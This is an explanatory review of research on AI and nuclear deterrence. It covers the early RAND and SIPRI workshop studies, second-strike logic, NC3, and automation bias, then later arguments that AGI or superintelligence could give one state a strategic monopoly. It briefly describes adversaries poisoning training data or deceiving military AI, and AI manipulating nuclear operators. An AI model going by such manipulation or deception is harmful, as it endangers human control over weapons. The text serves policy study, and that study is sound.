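# How research on AI and nuclear stability moved from narrow machine learning to AGI

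## Nuclear stability and the kinds of AI at issue

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking a state or its allies by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and since about 2017 researchers have studied whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make a war between them more or less likely. The studies of 2018–2021 dealt mainly with machine learning in sensors, autonomous vehicles and decision aids, and most set human-level AI aside. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether the most capable general models, or stronger systems that may follow them, could end nuclear deterrence, and whether the race to build them could start a war.

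In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that if deterrence survives, fear of reprisal will continue to limit what even the leader in AI can impose on a nuclear-armed rival. Without deterrence, they argued, the leader could threaten and dominate its adversaries in a way no state can today.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Strategists care less about how many nuclear weapons a state owns than about how many would survive an attack. A state that can absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate with devastating force has a second-strike capability. When two rivals both have this capability, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which grew out of workshops at the RAND Corporation, describes this as a condition that both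 Cold War superpowers hoped to escape rather than a strategy.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat deterrence as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never entered total war. The statistical evidence is less settled. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite research in which nuclear-armed states go to war less often, but also work that questions the methods behind such results. Extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on an ally, has always been less credible. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris.

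A short calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why survival matters so much. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I the up-front cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even when the prize V satisfies

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

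If D is 100 and I is 1, in arbitrary units, and the strike has a one-in-ten chance of working, attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than 910. At nine chances in ten, the threshold falls to about 12, and at ninety-nine in a hundred, to about 2. The bombs are equally destructive in all three cases. Only π, the chance that the strike works, changes, and better sensors and aim would raise it. The model is crude, since no real leader would know π and a strike that destroys most of an arsenal still leaves some weapons for retaliation, but most arguments about AI and deterrence are ultimately about π.

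A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate at all, it is a disarming first strike, which strategists also call a "splendid first strike". A state may instead aim for damage limitation, which means destroying enough weapons to make retaliation less harmful, but not enough to prevent it. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that military planners continued to consider counterforce attacks throughout the era of mutual assured destruction.

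In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), Lieber and Press describe three ways states protect their nuclear weapons: they harden them (in concrete silos, for example), hide them, or build so many that some will survive. Hardening has lost much of its value. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If one warhead were aimed at each of 200 silos, about 182 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and about 20 at the 2017 odds. With two independent warheads per silo, the 2017 odds would leave about 2. Twenty missiles could still destroy many cities, so an attack with one warhead per silo would only limit the damage from retaliation. An attack with two per silo would come close to disarming an enemy that kept all its nuclear weapons in silos.

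That last condition is why states hide weapons. A submarine on patrol or a missile on a truck presents no fixed point to aim at. An attacker must either know where the launcher is at the moment the warhead arrives or bombard the whole area in which it might be. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile land-based missiles, as Geist and Lohn note. The United States keeps its land-based missiles in silos and hides its weapons at sea. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic nuclear forces lists 14 American missile submarines. In September 2022, under the counting rules of New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, submarine missiles carried 981 of the 1,420 deployed American warheads. (The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, so the true share at sea was somewhat lower.)

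Hiding weapons does not guarantee their survival either. Lieber and Press point out that for parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They describe a continuing contest between hiders and seekers, and in 2017 they thought hiding was harder than ever. Much of the later dispute about AI is about who wins that contest.

### First-strike, crisis and arms-race stability

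Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race to build arms. Geist and Lohn split it into parts that operate over different spans of time:

- First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without serious fear of a devastating reply.
- Crisis stability concerns the days or weeks of a confrontation such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when leaders are afraid to back down and forces are on the move. A crisis is stable if the parties can get through it without escalation.
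- Arms-race stability exists when neither side has, or fears that the other will get, a military advantage worth exploiting.

Not everyone divides the subject this way. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that people who wanted to redefine strategic stability had never agreed on a definition. Pollack, in a 2017 talk to physicists, used "crisis stability" and "first-strike stability" to mean the same thing. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats first-strike stability as the core of strategic stability and adds that war can still occur in a stable situation, but only deliberately. The finer division is worth keeping because a measure can help one kind of stability and damage another.

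Automatic retaliation is the clearest case. A machine that launches every surviving missile once it detects a nuclear attack would retaliate even if the country's leaders were dead or had lost their nerve, so an attacker could not hope to escape retaliation by striking first. This makes it close to ideal for first-strike stability. Geist and Lohn write that in a crisis the same arrangement is "a recipe for disaster", because a false signal or a single accident can set off the whole arsenal and nobody can call it back. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. A launch system wired directly to those sensors would have had no person to make that judgment.

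The Soviet Union considered building such a machine. According to Geist and Lohn, it decided against a fully automatic version, "Dead Hand", and chose a system called Perimeter that kept a human in the chain. Schwartz and Horowitz use both names for the same system. They write that, once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion, then checked for a live link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Accounts still conflict on the details, and Horowitz notes that historians disagree on whether the system ever became fully operational.

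Some experimental evidence suggests why states might be tempted to automate nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to react to Russian threats during an imagined invasion of Estonia. All three experiments gave some evidence that a nuclear threat was more believable or effective if a machine rather than a human would carry it out, though the evidence varied between them. Survey responses are very different from decisions in a war, but the result fits the theory that an automated threat is both credible and dangerous because the state making it has given up the means of backing down.

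A state launches a pre-emptive attack because its leaders believe an enemy is about to attack, and a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining an advantage in the future, perhaps years away. Crises create the fear that leads to pre-emption, whereas a long technological race gives a state that is falling behind a motive for prevention. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" interchangeably.

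### What NC3 does

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack do not deter anyone if orders cannot reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3.

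Suppose an enemy launches a long-range missile at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes, and ground radars then track it in mid-flight. The warning system checks for agreement between two sensors that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot cause an alarm. Officers pass their assessment to the president, who confers with advisers and decides how to respond. Command posts, some of them aircraft, relay any order to silos, bombers and submarines. An intercontinental missile can arrive in less than thirty minutes, so all of this must either happen before it lands or be able to continue after the explosions.

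Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the governing rule as "always/never". The system must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, in any conditions, and must never allow a launch or detonation by accident or without that order. These two requirements conflict, because adding ways for an order to get through can also add ways for something to go wrong.

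The Pentagon divides the work of NC3 into monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them, so "AI in nuclear command" can mean different things. Software that spots a missile launch in satellite data belongs to monitoring, while a language model that drafts options for a president belongs to planning or decision-making. Either could mislead the person who releases a weapon, although neither releases one itself.

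An attacker could also target NC3. By cutting the links between leaders and weapons, it might escape retaliation without having to find any submarines. Fear of this kind of decapitation drove the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists fast autonomous attacks on command and control among the ways AI could weaken a second-strike capability, along with the better-known danger that AI will locate the weapons.

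### Narrow machine learning, frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from patterns in data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Narrow machine learning means systems trained for one kind of task. A program that recognises missile launchers in images, for example, may be faster than any analyst but useless for everything else. The early studies were mostly about such systems and game-playing programs like AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go.

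Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A judgement about "frontier AI" from 2023 therefore concerns much weaker models than one from late 2026.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people, but there is no agreed precise definition. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) defines it as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for this in ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent; neither is a current frontier model. Horowitz defines AGI as an AI that can take broad instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve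 new problems. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports speculation, including from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the same system can pass or fail depending on how the tester puts the definition into practice.

The choice of definition matters a great deal for nuclear questions. An AI that matches a well-educated adult gives a state a very large supply of analysts and engineers, but whether they could find a submarine also depends on oceans, sensors and time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead assumes that the first state to get an AGI aligned with it dominates its rival in every domain and need not fear a second strike. That assumption already implies that AGI ends deterrence. When two authors disagree about what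 AGI would do to deterrence, it is worth checking first whether they mean the same kind of AI.

Definitions of superintelligence vary similarly, but all require greater capability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage (a scheme they call MAIM), define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* requires it to exceed human abilities in all strategically important domains. This definition is narrower but comes closer to presupposing military success, since those domains presumably include hunting submarines. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* requires superiority in every cognitive field.

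These categories also overlap. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a general system could affect nuclear forces directly, for instance in intelligence work, or could speed up progress in narrow military AI. In the second case, the system that finds a missile launcher would still be a narrow image classifier of the kind people worried about in 2018, but it would arrive sooner or work better because a general system helped build it.

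### Telling a changed conclusion from a changed subject

An early conclusion counts as revised if later work gives reasons against it, kept if later work argues for it or relies on it, and unexamined if later work neither defends nor disputes it. A revised conclusion has not necessarily been refuted, because the reasons against it may be poor. If some researchers dispute a conclusion while others still rely on it, the verdict includes both facts. Silence is not evidence for or against a conclusion, since researchers may stop discussing a problem because it was solved or because another topic interested them more.

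The main risk in reading this research is mistaking a change of authors or subject for a change of mind. Geist and Lohn gave superintelligence little room in 2018 because they thought it would either save humanity from nuclear war or have many other ways to destroy it, which would leave nuclear strategy with little to contribute. Seven years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a strategy around superintelligence. Their paper is relevant to whether Geist and Lohn were right to set the subject aside, but concern about superintelligence does not by itself undermine Geist and Lohn's conclusions about tracking mobile missiles.

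New tools create the same illusion. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) observes frontier models making decisions in simulated nuclear crises, an experiment nobody could have run in 2018 because the models did not exist. Its findings can extend or contradict the early work on decision aids only where both address the same claim.

Changes of view are easier to identify by comparing work from authors who wrote in both periods. Horowitz published on autonomous systems and nuclear stability in 2019, with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, and returned to the subject in 2026. The later article still covers only algorithms built for a specific task, not AGI, so a difference between the two would be better evidence of a change of view than any contrast between a RAND paper on missile launchers and a manifesto on superintelligence.

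## What the studies of 2018–2021 concluded

When Geist and Lohn published their RAND paper in 2018, few researchers had written about AI and nuclear weapons. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, date the growth of interest to 2017 and describe the work since then as scarce, largely Western and often abstract. Three groups did much of the detailed work: RAND, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Horowitz with his co-authors in the United States. Six of their conclusions bear on the later argument about AGI:

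1. A state's belief that a rival can destroy its nuclear forces can be as destabilising as a real ability to do so.
2. The danger is greatest just after a new capability arrives.
3. Better sensing threatens hidden nuclear forces, mobile missile launchers above all.
4. Faster conventional war leaves leaders less time for nuclear decisions.
5. People should keep the decision to launch.
6. Nuclear strategists can set superintelligence aside, and sudden and gradual progress in AI pose much the same nuclear problems.

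No study argues for all six with equal force. On hidden forces and human control, the experts disagreed openly.

### Workshops, history and almost no data

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops where nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials discussed how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. Geist and Lohn based their paper on these discussions.

The workshop in Santa Monica had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers assumed that world politics would be easier to predict than AI, so they started from four imagined crises:

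- The New START treaty collapses and Russia gains a significant lead in strategic nuclear weapons.
- China expands its arsenal until it matches those of Russia and the United States.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and succeeds in making an invading Indian force withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China.

Participants worked out what forces each state would have and which uses of AI might interest it. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a confrontation less stable, but also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

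Nineteen people met in San Francisco. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups to discuss whether AI could track an enemy's nuclear forces, whether it should advise leaders in a crisis, and what people hoping to control AI could learn from nuclear arms control. Fifteen people, including officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, attended the workshop in Arlington, Virginia, where they were asked what to do about the problems the others had raised. They proposed countering tracking by attacking the enemy's sensors and communications rather than the AI itself.

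The workshops had at most 50 participants, all of them invited. Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI engineers among them cared more about AI safety than is typical of their field, so the paper may underrepresent people who thought AI would change little. Agreement at the workshops is useful evidence of how informed people reasoned in 2017, but it does not measure AI's effect on nuclear stability.

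SIPRI also used workshops and held them in more places. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) collected essays by 14 experts after a meeting in Stockholm in May 2018. SIPRI held further meetings in Beijing, Colombo and New York because it expected the effects of AI to differ between regions. For the project's final report in 2020, Boulanin and colleagues also searched public sources for AI programmes in the eight states that openly declare nuclear weapons (Israel does not), but often found little. For North Korea, they had to infer military interest from university papers on detecting network intrusions and guiding robots, and they found no public evidence that the country had applied machine learning to its nuclear forces.

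Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued mainly from history and from research on how people use machines. Their cases include Cold War warning systems, airline crashes and accidental shootings by air defences. Horowitz used a similar method in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article on autonomous weapons. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the article draws on classic security studies and military history to examine how such weapons could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation in war.

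These methods were a reasonable response to a lack of data. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a machine meant to warn of a surprise nuclear attack therefore has no real examples to learn from. Even a human analyst could struggle to tell a state preparing to strike first from one preparing to retaliate against a strike it expects. A warning system could also perform well for years in peacetime without giving any evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. Geist and Lohn add that the same lack of data limits human judgement, and that simulations and wargames might help both people and machines. It also limits the studies themselves, whose conclusions are arguments with historical support that no one could test directly.

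### Why superintelligence received so little attention

The experts RAND consulted held four main views about the future of AI, which Geist and Lohn describe as follows:

- In a plateau, progress stops once current techniques mature.
- In continuous incremental progress, modest gains in chips, algorithms and data add up to a great change by 2040.
- In a limited breakout, AI improves in a sudden jump but remains worse than people in some respects. A program might rewrite itself, for example, until it reaches the limits of its hardware.
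- In the most extreme view, AI reaches superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the final climb might take only hours or minutes.

Geist and Lohn argued that the two extremes of AI progress, a stall and superintelligence, had "only limited relevance" to nuclear warfare. They reasoned that if AI stalled, the nuclear balance would stay much as it was, while a superintelligence would save or destroy humanity regardless of what nuclear strategists did. They also reported that most AI experts did not seem to regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable.

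The reasoning is sound if nobody controls the superintelligence, because a machine that pursues its own ends, good or bad, has no use for a national nuclear strategy. But the two outcomes leave out a superintelligence that obeys one government and that rival governments must then deter or disarm. The paper comes close to ruling this out in its table of expert opinion, where one camp expects a superintelligence to resist both sabotage and human control. The decision to set superintelligence aside depends on ruling out this case, but the paper does not argue the point at length.

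The paper then treated sudden and gradual progress as nearly the same problem. It argued that by 2040 either path would lead to AI that was better than people at some things, worse at others, and still made mistakes, and that those mistakes would drive the nuclear risk. This argument covers only the outcome after more than two decades. The two paths might not be equally safe in the years before then, since a sudden jump might give one state a capability before its rivals had time to prepare.

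SIPRI's studies set general AI aside for a different reason. Boulanin wrote in 2019 that even the most optimistic AI researchers admitted that AGI would remain science fiction for the foreseeable future, and the final report repeated the sentence almost word for word in 2020. Both cite a news article about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, will happen by 2045. This is poor support, because Kurzweil is an optimist who did give a date, though a distant one. The 2019 volume made a better argument, that armed forces were more likely to suffer harm by trusting existing AI too much, since it could fail badly when conditions differed even slightly from those of its training.

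Horowitz and colleagues focused on older technology rather than AGI. By "autonomous systems" they mostly meant software that follows if-then rules, like that in airliners and nuclear power plants. They judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, because an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs or corrupt its training data. They also expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late. They dismissed warnings that out-of-control AI could start a third world war as exaggerated.

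One advantage of this narrow focus is that even a reader who thought AGI impossible would have good reason to take the other five conclusions seriously. They require only frightened governments, hurried commanders and operators who trust computers too much, all of which existed long before AlphaGo.

### Three camps, and the power of belief

Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into three camps according to what they expected from AI that was powerful but still fallible.

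"Complacents" thought that even advanced AI could not solve the hard problems. They doubted that by 2040 it could obtain enough data or tell real launchers from decoys. They argued that a machine could interpret the signs of nuclear escalation better than people only if it were better than people at nearly everything.

"Alarmists" thought AI would expose existing weapons or otherwise upset the balance. Some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. A few had worked on earlier attempts to build such algorithms and remembered how poorly they performed.

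"Subversionists" focused on how easily an enemy could trick AI. The enemy could hack the system, corrupt the training data or make small changes to the inputs, perhaps by moving its forces in a misleading pattern. The effect on stability depends on which state is confident that it can trick the other. A state that is sure it can fool an enemy's tracking system can worry less about losing its missiles. But a state that thinks it can fool an enemy's warning system may decide that a surprise attack would work.

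The most important claim in the early literature is that AI can raise the risk of nuclear war before it works well. The break-even calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps show why. Suppose an AI tracking system gives a first strike a one in ten chance of destroying the target's arsenal, but the target believes the chance is nine in ten. The target then has strong reason to expect a strike, even though the attacker has no good reason to launch one. In a crisis, the target may put its missiles on higher alert, authorize junior commanders to fire them, or launch before it loses them. Each of these steps makes war more likely.

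Geist and Lohn went further and suggested that a nearly effective capability "might be even more dangerous than one that already works", because it leaves both sides uncertain. The SIPRI researchers reached a similar view, reasoning that a government can count a rival's missiles from space but cannot easily inspect the rival's algorithms. Jean-Marc Rickli, writing in Boulanin's volume, therefore wanted nuclear powers to make clear communication about their AI a high priority. Boulanin and colleagues added that a rival's mere investment in AI, even outside its nuclear forces, could make a state fear for its own future ability to retaliate.

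Russia's behaviour gives this some support. In November 2015 Russian television showed a slide describing Status-6, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very large warhead, in a leak that most Western observers thought was deliberate. Geist and Lohn interpret the weapon as a response to America's missile defences and its skill at targeting nuclear forces. They also link Russia's fear of these capabilities to its return to large silo-based missiles, which it had once planned to abandon. These missiles probably could not survive a first strike unaided, so Russia would be under pressure to launch them during an attack, or even before one.

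These cases show that fear of a rival's technology can lead a state to build dangerous weapons, which is a failure of arms-race stability, but there is no known example of a mistaken belief about AI making a state fire first. Missile defence and precise conventional weapons, as well as AI, contributed to Russia's fears. Boulanin and colleagues thought it too early to judge the net effect of AI on nuclear risk, and found it hard to imagine AI causing nuclear use without political tension and poor communication.

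### When a new capability is most dangerous

Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that the riskiest period would come right after AI gained a new capability, such as tracking launchers or advising on escalation. At first, states would know little about what the system could do and where it would fail. They might use it too early, or a rival might overestimate it. With time the system would become more reliable, or at least people would learn its limits. Geist and Lohn suggested that it might eventually make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced and so increase stability.

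This hopeful ending depended on states developing the capability in peacetime, with enough time to improve it before they relied on it. If it first appeared during a confrontation, they would not have that time.

Horowitz and colleagues also collected evidence on a further difficulty, automation bias. People are slow to trust a new machine, but once they do, they tend to accept its output even when there are signs that it is wrong. In flight simulators, people with very good but imperfect automated aids missed problems that the aids failed to report, and followed the aids against their own training. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but they believed incorrect radar signals, and army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question.

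The Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, and its record suggests that familiarity can be dangerous. A new system is risky because nobody understands it, but after it has worked many times, people can stop checking it. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, because a long run of quiet years includes no real attack to test the system against. The workshop participants were probably right that ignorance fades with time, but they had less reason to assume that the overall risk also falls.

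### Hidden forces and faster wars

The early authors agreed that AI would help a state search for an enemy's nuclear weapons, but disagreed on whether the search would ever be good enough to matter militarily.

In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI against the Soviet Union's mobile missiles. Its software would have turned reconnaissance data into targeting plans for manned B-2 bombers. Geist and Lohn thought that modern machine learning could make such goals achievable, because it was improving the tasks involved, including analysing images and combining data from many sensors. They singled out mobile launchers because Russia and China depend on them, and because even a modest improvement in tracking might make both countries feel unsafe. RAND's own modelling suggested that destroying launchers would remain very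 difficult even for an attacker that knew where they were, since they could move while a missile was on its way.

At the San Francisco workshop, one group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to produce fakes good enough to fool another. The group thought that most machine learning was inherently open to such deception, so states could use the same methods to hide their launchers.

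Horowitz and colleagues were also sceptical. They were responding to Lieber and Press, who argued that better sensors and robotics were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. They thought this assumed that the attacker's sensors would keep working in a war and that the defender would not jam, deceive or destroy them. An attacker would also have to find all of a country's mobile weapons and hit them at nearly the same time. After locating a submarine, the attacker would have to follow it until a weapon arrived. A single surviving warhead could destroy a city, and they thought even a low probability of that might be enough to deter an attack.

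The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Geist and Lohn did not claim that AI would make a disarming strike work, and Horowitz and colleagues accepted that a state that believed its arsenal was vulnerable might behave differently in a crisis. The safest conclusion from the evidence of the time is that better tracking would frighten states with mobile missiles, whether or not it made a disarming strike possible.

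The effect also depends on who has the technology. Boulanin and colleagues argued that AI could weaken a smaller rival's deterrent if a dominant power had it, but could restore the balance if a weaker power used it to improve its own forces. Similarly, Horowitz and colleagues argued that a large lead in autonomous weapons could push the losing side in a conventional war towards nuclear threats, but that commercial AI spreads quickly and might instead narrow the gap between armies.

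Horowitz suggested in his chapter for Boulanin's volume that the greatest risk might come from using AI to fight conventional wars faster. Autonomous aircraft and weapons can react more quickly than people, so a military that relies on them can sustain faster operations. Its opponent may fear losing before its leaders understand what is happening. If that opponent has nuclear weapons and doubts that they would survive, it may prepare to launch on warning of an attack, hand launch authority to field commanders or strike first.

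Other contributors described different routes from conventional fighting to nuclear war. Frank Sauer feared that autonomous systems on opposing sides would react to one another and escalate within a split second. Justin Bronk wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft could threaten the air defences that protect a state's most important sites. A state without other means of defence could then come under pressure to use nuclear weapons.

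Horowitz and colleagues also gave the best reply to this argument. Automated analysis could give leaders more time by helping them make sense of large amounts of information and see that no surprise attack was under way. They noted that faster reactions may help a side if only that side has them, but harm both sides if both do. The early authors had no war between two heavily automated forces to study, so their case rests on the general observation that frightened leaders with little time make worse decisions. That observation is plausible, but it cannot be used to estimate how much time AI would take away.

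### Who should decide to launch

Most of the early authors wanted people to keep control of nuclear launch, but they did not think this would be enough. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that having a human "in the loop" would not eliminate accidents, since that person may simply trust the machine. They also predicted that states that fear a disarming strike would take the greatest risks with automation. Such a state may accept more false alarms, or a more automatic launch system, to make sure that it can respond, while a state confident of its ability to retaliate can be more careful. They cited research in which Chinese officials worry most about missing a real attack, while American officials worry first about a false warning.

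The same logic applies to uncrewed weapons. The general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a person on board the new B-21. A Russian general had said in 2012 that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Horowitz and colleagues thought that a nuclear-armed drone on patrol would be hard to keep under control, since the link to its operators could fail and nobody on board could switch it off. Russia's nuclear-armed Status-6, at its reported top speed of 70 knots, would need about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments might be negotiating an end to the war while it was still on its way.

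Automation had a serious argument in its favor. According to former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues, the Perimeter system was meant to calm the Soviet Union's own leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten the United States. In Boulanin's volume, Petr Topychkanov reported that Russia decided in 2011 to reactivate a fully automated version. That conflicts with the accounts in the RAND paper and in Horowitz and colleagues, in which a person always made the final decision.

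Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent effective (quoted in *Out of the Loop Again*, 2025). RAND's participants disagreed about a milder proposal, AI that only advises leaders in a crisis. Some wanted to keep the task strictly human, and others called that unrealistic. Geist and Lohn noticed that younger participants seemed more comfortable with AI advice.

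The Soviet computer program VRYAN could not launch weapons, but it shows what can go wrong even when a computer only gives advice and people make every decision. The KGB built it during the Cold War to compare Soviet and American strength and identify when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what their leaders already feared, and the program's assessments then confirmed those fears. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that many of the leaders had trained as engineers and may have found its numbers especially convincing. In 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness because it feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

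## The case that advanced AI could end nuclear deterrence

RAND and SIPRI set general AI aside partly because few experts thought it was close. Opinion then shifted quickly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), forecasts have since moved earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

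The claim that AGI or superintelligence could end nuclear deterrence came mostly from people who work on AI rather than from nuclear specialists. Rendall and colleagues observe that international relations scholars still write overwhelmingly about narrow AI. In 2014, Bostrom considered whether the first group to build a superintelligence could take over the world. Ten years later, others began to explain what this would mean for nuclear weapons.

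### From military dominance to a strategic monopoly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He accepts that the United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and still keep the balance of power, because its strengths elsewhere would compensate. But he argues that a state behind in superintelligence could not compensate this way, because its rival would move ahead in everything.

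Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

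The Gulf War is weak evidence for the nuclear part of this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. An army can lose 31 tanks and still win easily, but an attacker that misses one missile submarine may lose many of its cities. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent. At that rate, three missiles would get through, and in a nuclear attack each would carry a nuclear warhead.

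Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished two kinds of advantage in March 2025. A state has "subnuclear dominance" if it can overpower its rivals in everything short of nuclear war while they keep the ability to retaliate. It has a "strategic monopoly" if it can also nullify their nuclear deterrents, which would leave them subject to its will. The Gulf War shows that a technological lead can produce subnuclear dominance, but it is much weaker evidence that such a lead can produce a strategic monopoly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison is limited in the same way, since the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities.

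In the same month, Goldstein and Salib argued that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who builds it first. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world. It could win proxy wars, and might start more of them, because nuclear threats are not credible when the stakes are low. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, for example. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. If deterrence fails, the winner could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

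Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could disable an arsenal, because nuclear bombs are old, simple technology, no network connects them, and seawater limits how well any sensor can detect submarines. But Goldstein and Salib still expect states that feel threatened to take drastic steps. A government might let more people order a launch in case an attack kills its leader, or build a system that launches automatically. A weaker state might hide a stockpile somewhere remote and threaten to detonate all of it at once. Missile defences could not prevent this, and it could cause a nuclear winter. These steps would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Even a mistaken fear of AGI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war, as RAND argued in 2018 about narrower AI.

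In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was likewise "not totally sure" the nuclear deterrent would hold against "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of very capable AI systems working together. Such AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei concedes that none of this may be feasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. His argument for caution would apply even if a strategic monopoly were fairly unlikely.

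### What has to be true

Amadori and colleagues call the general view the "dominance doctrine". When applied to nuclear weapons, it depends on five premises:

1. AI automates most military research.
2. The leading state gains many military technologies at about the same time.
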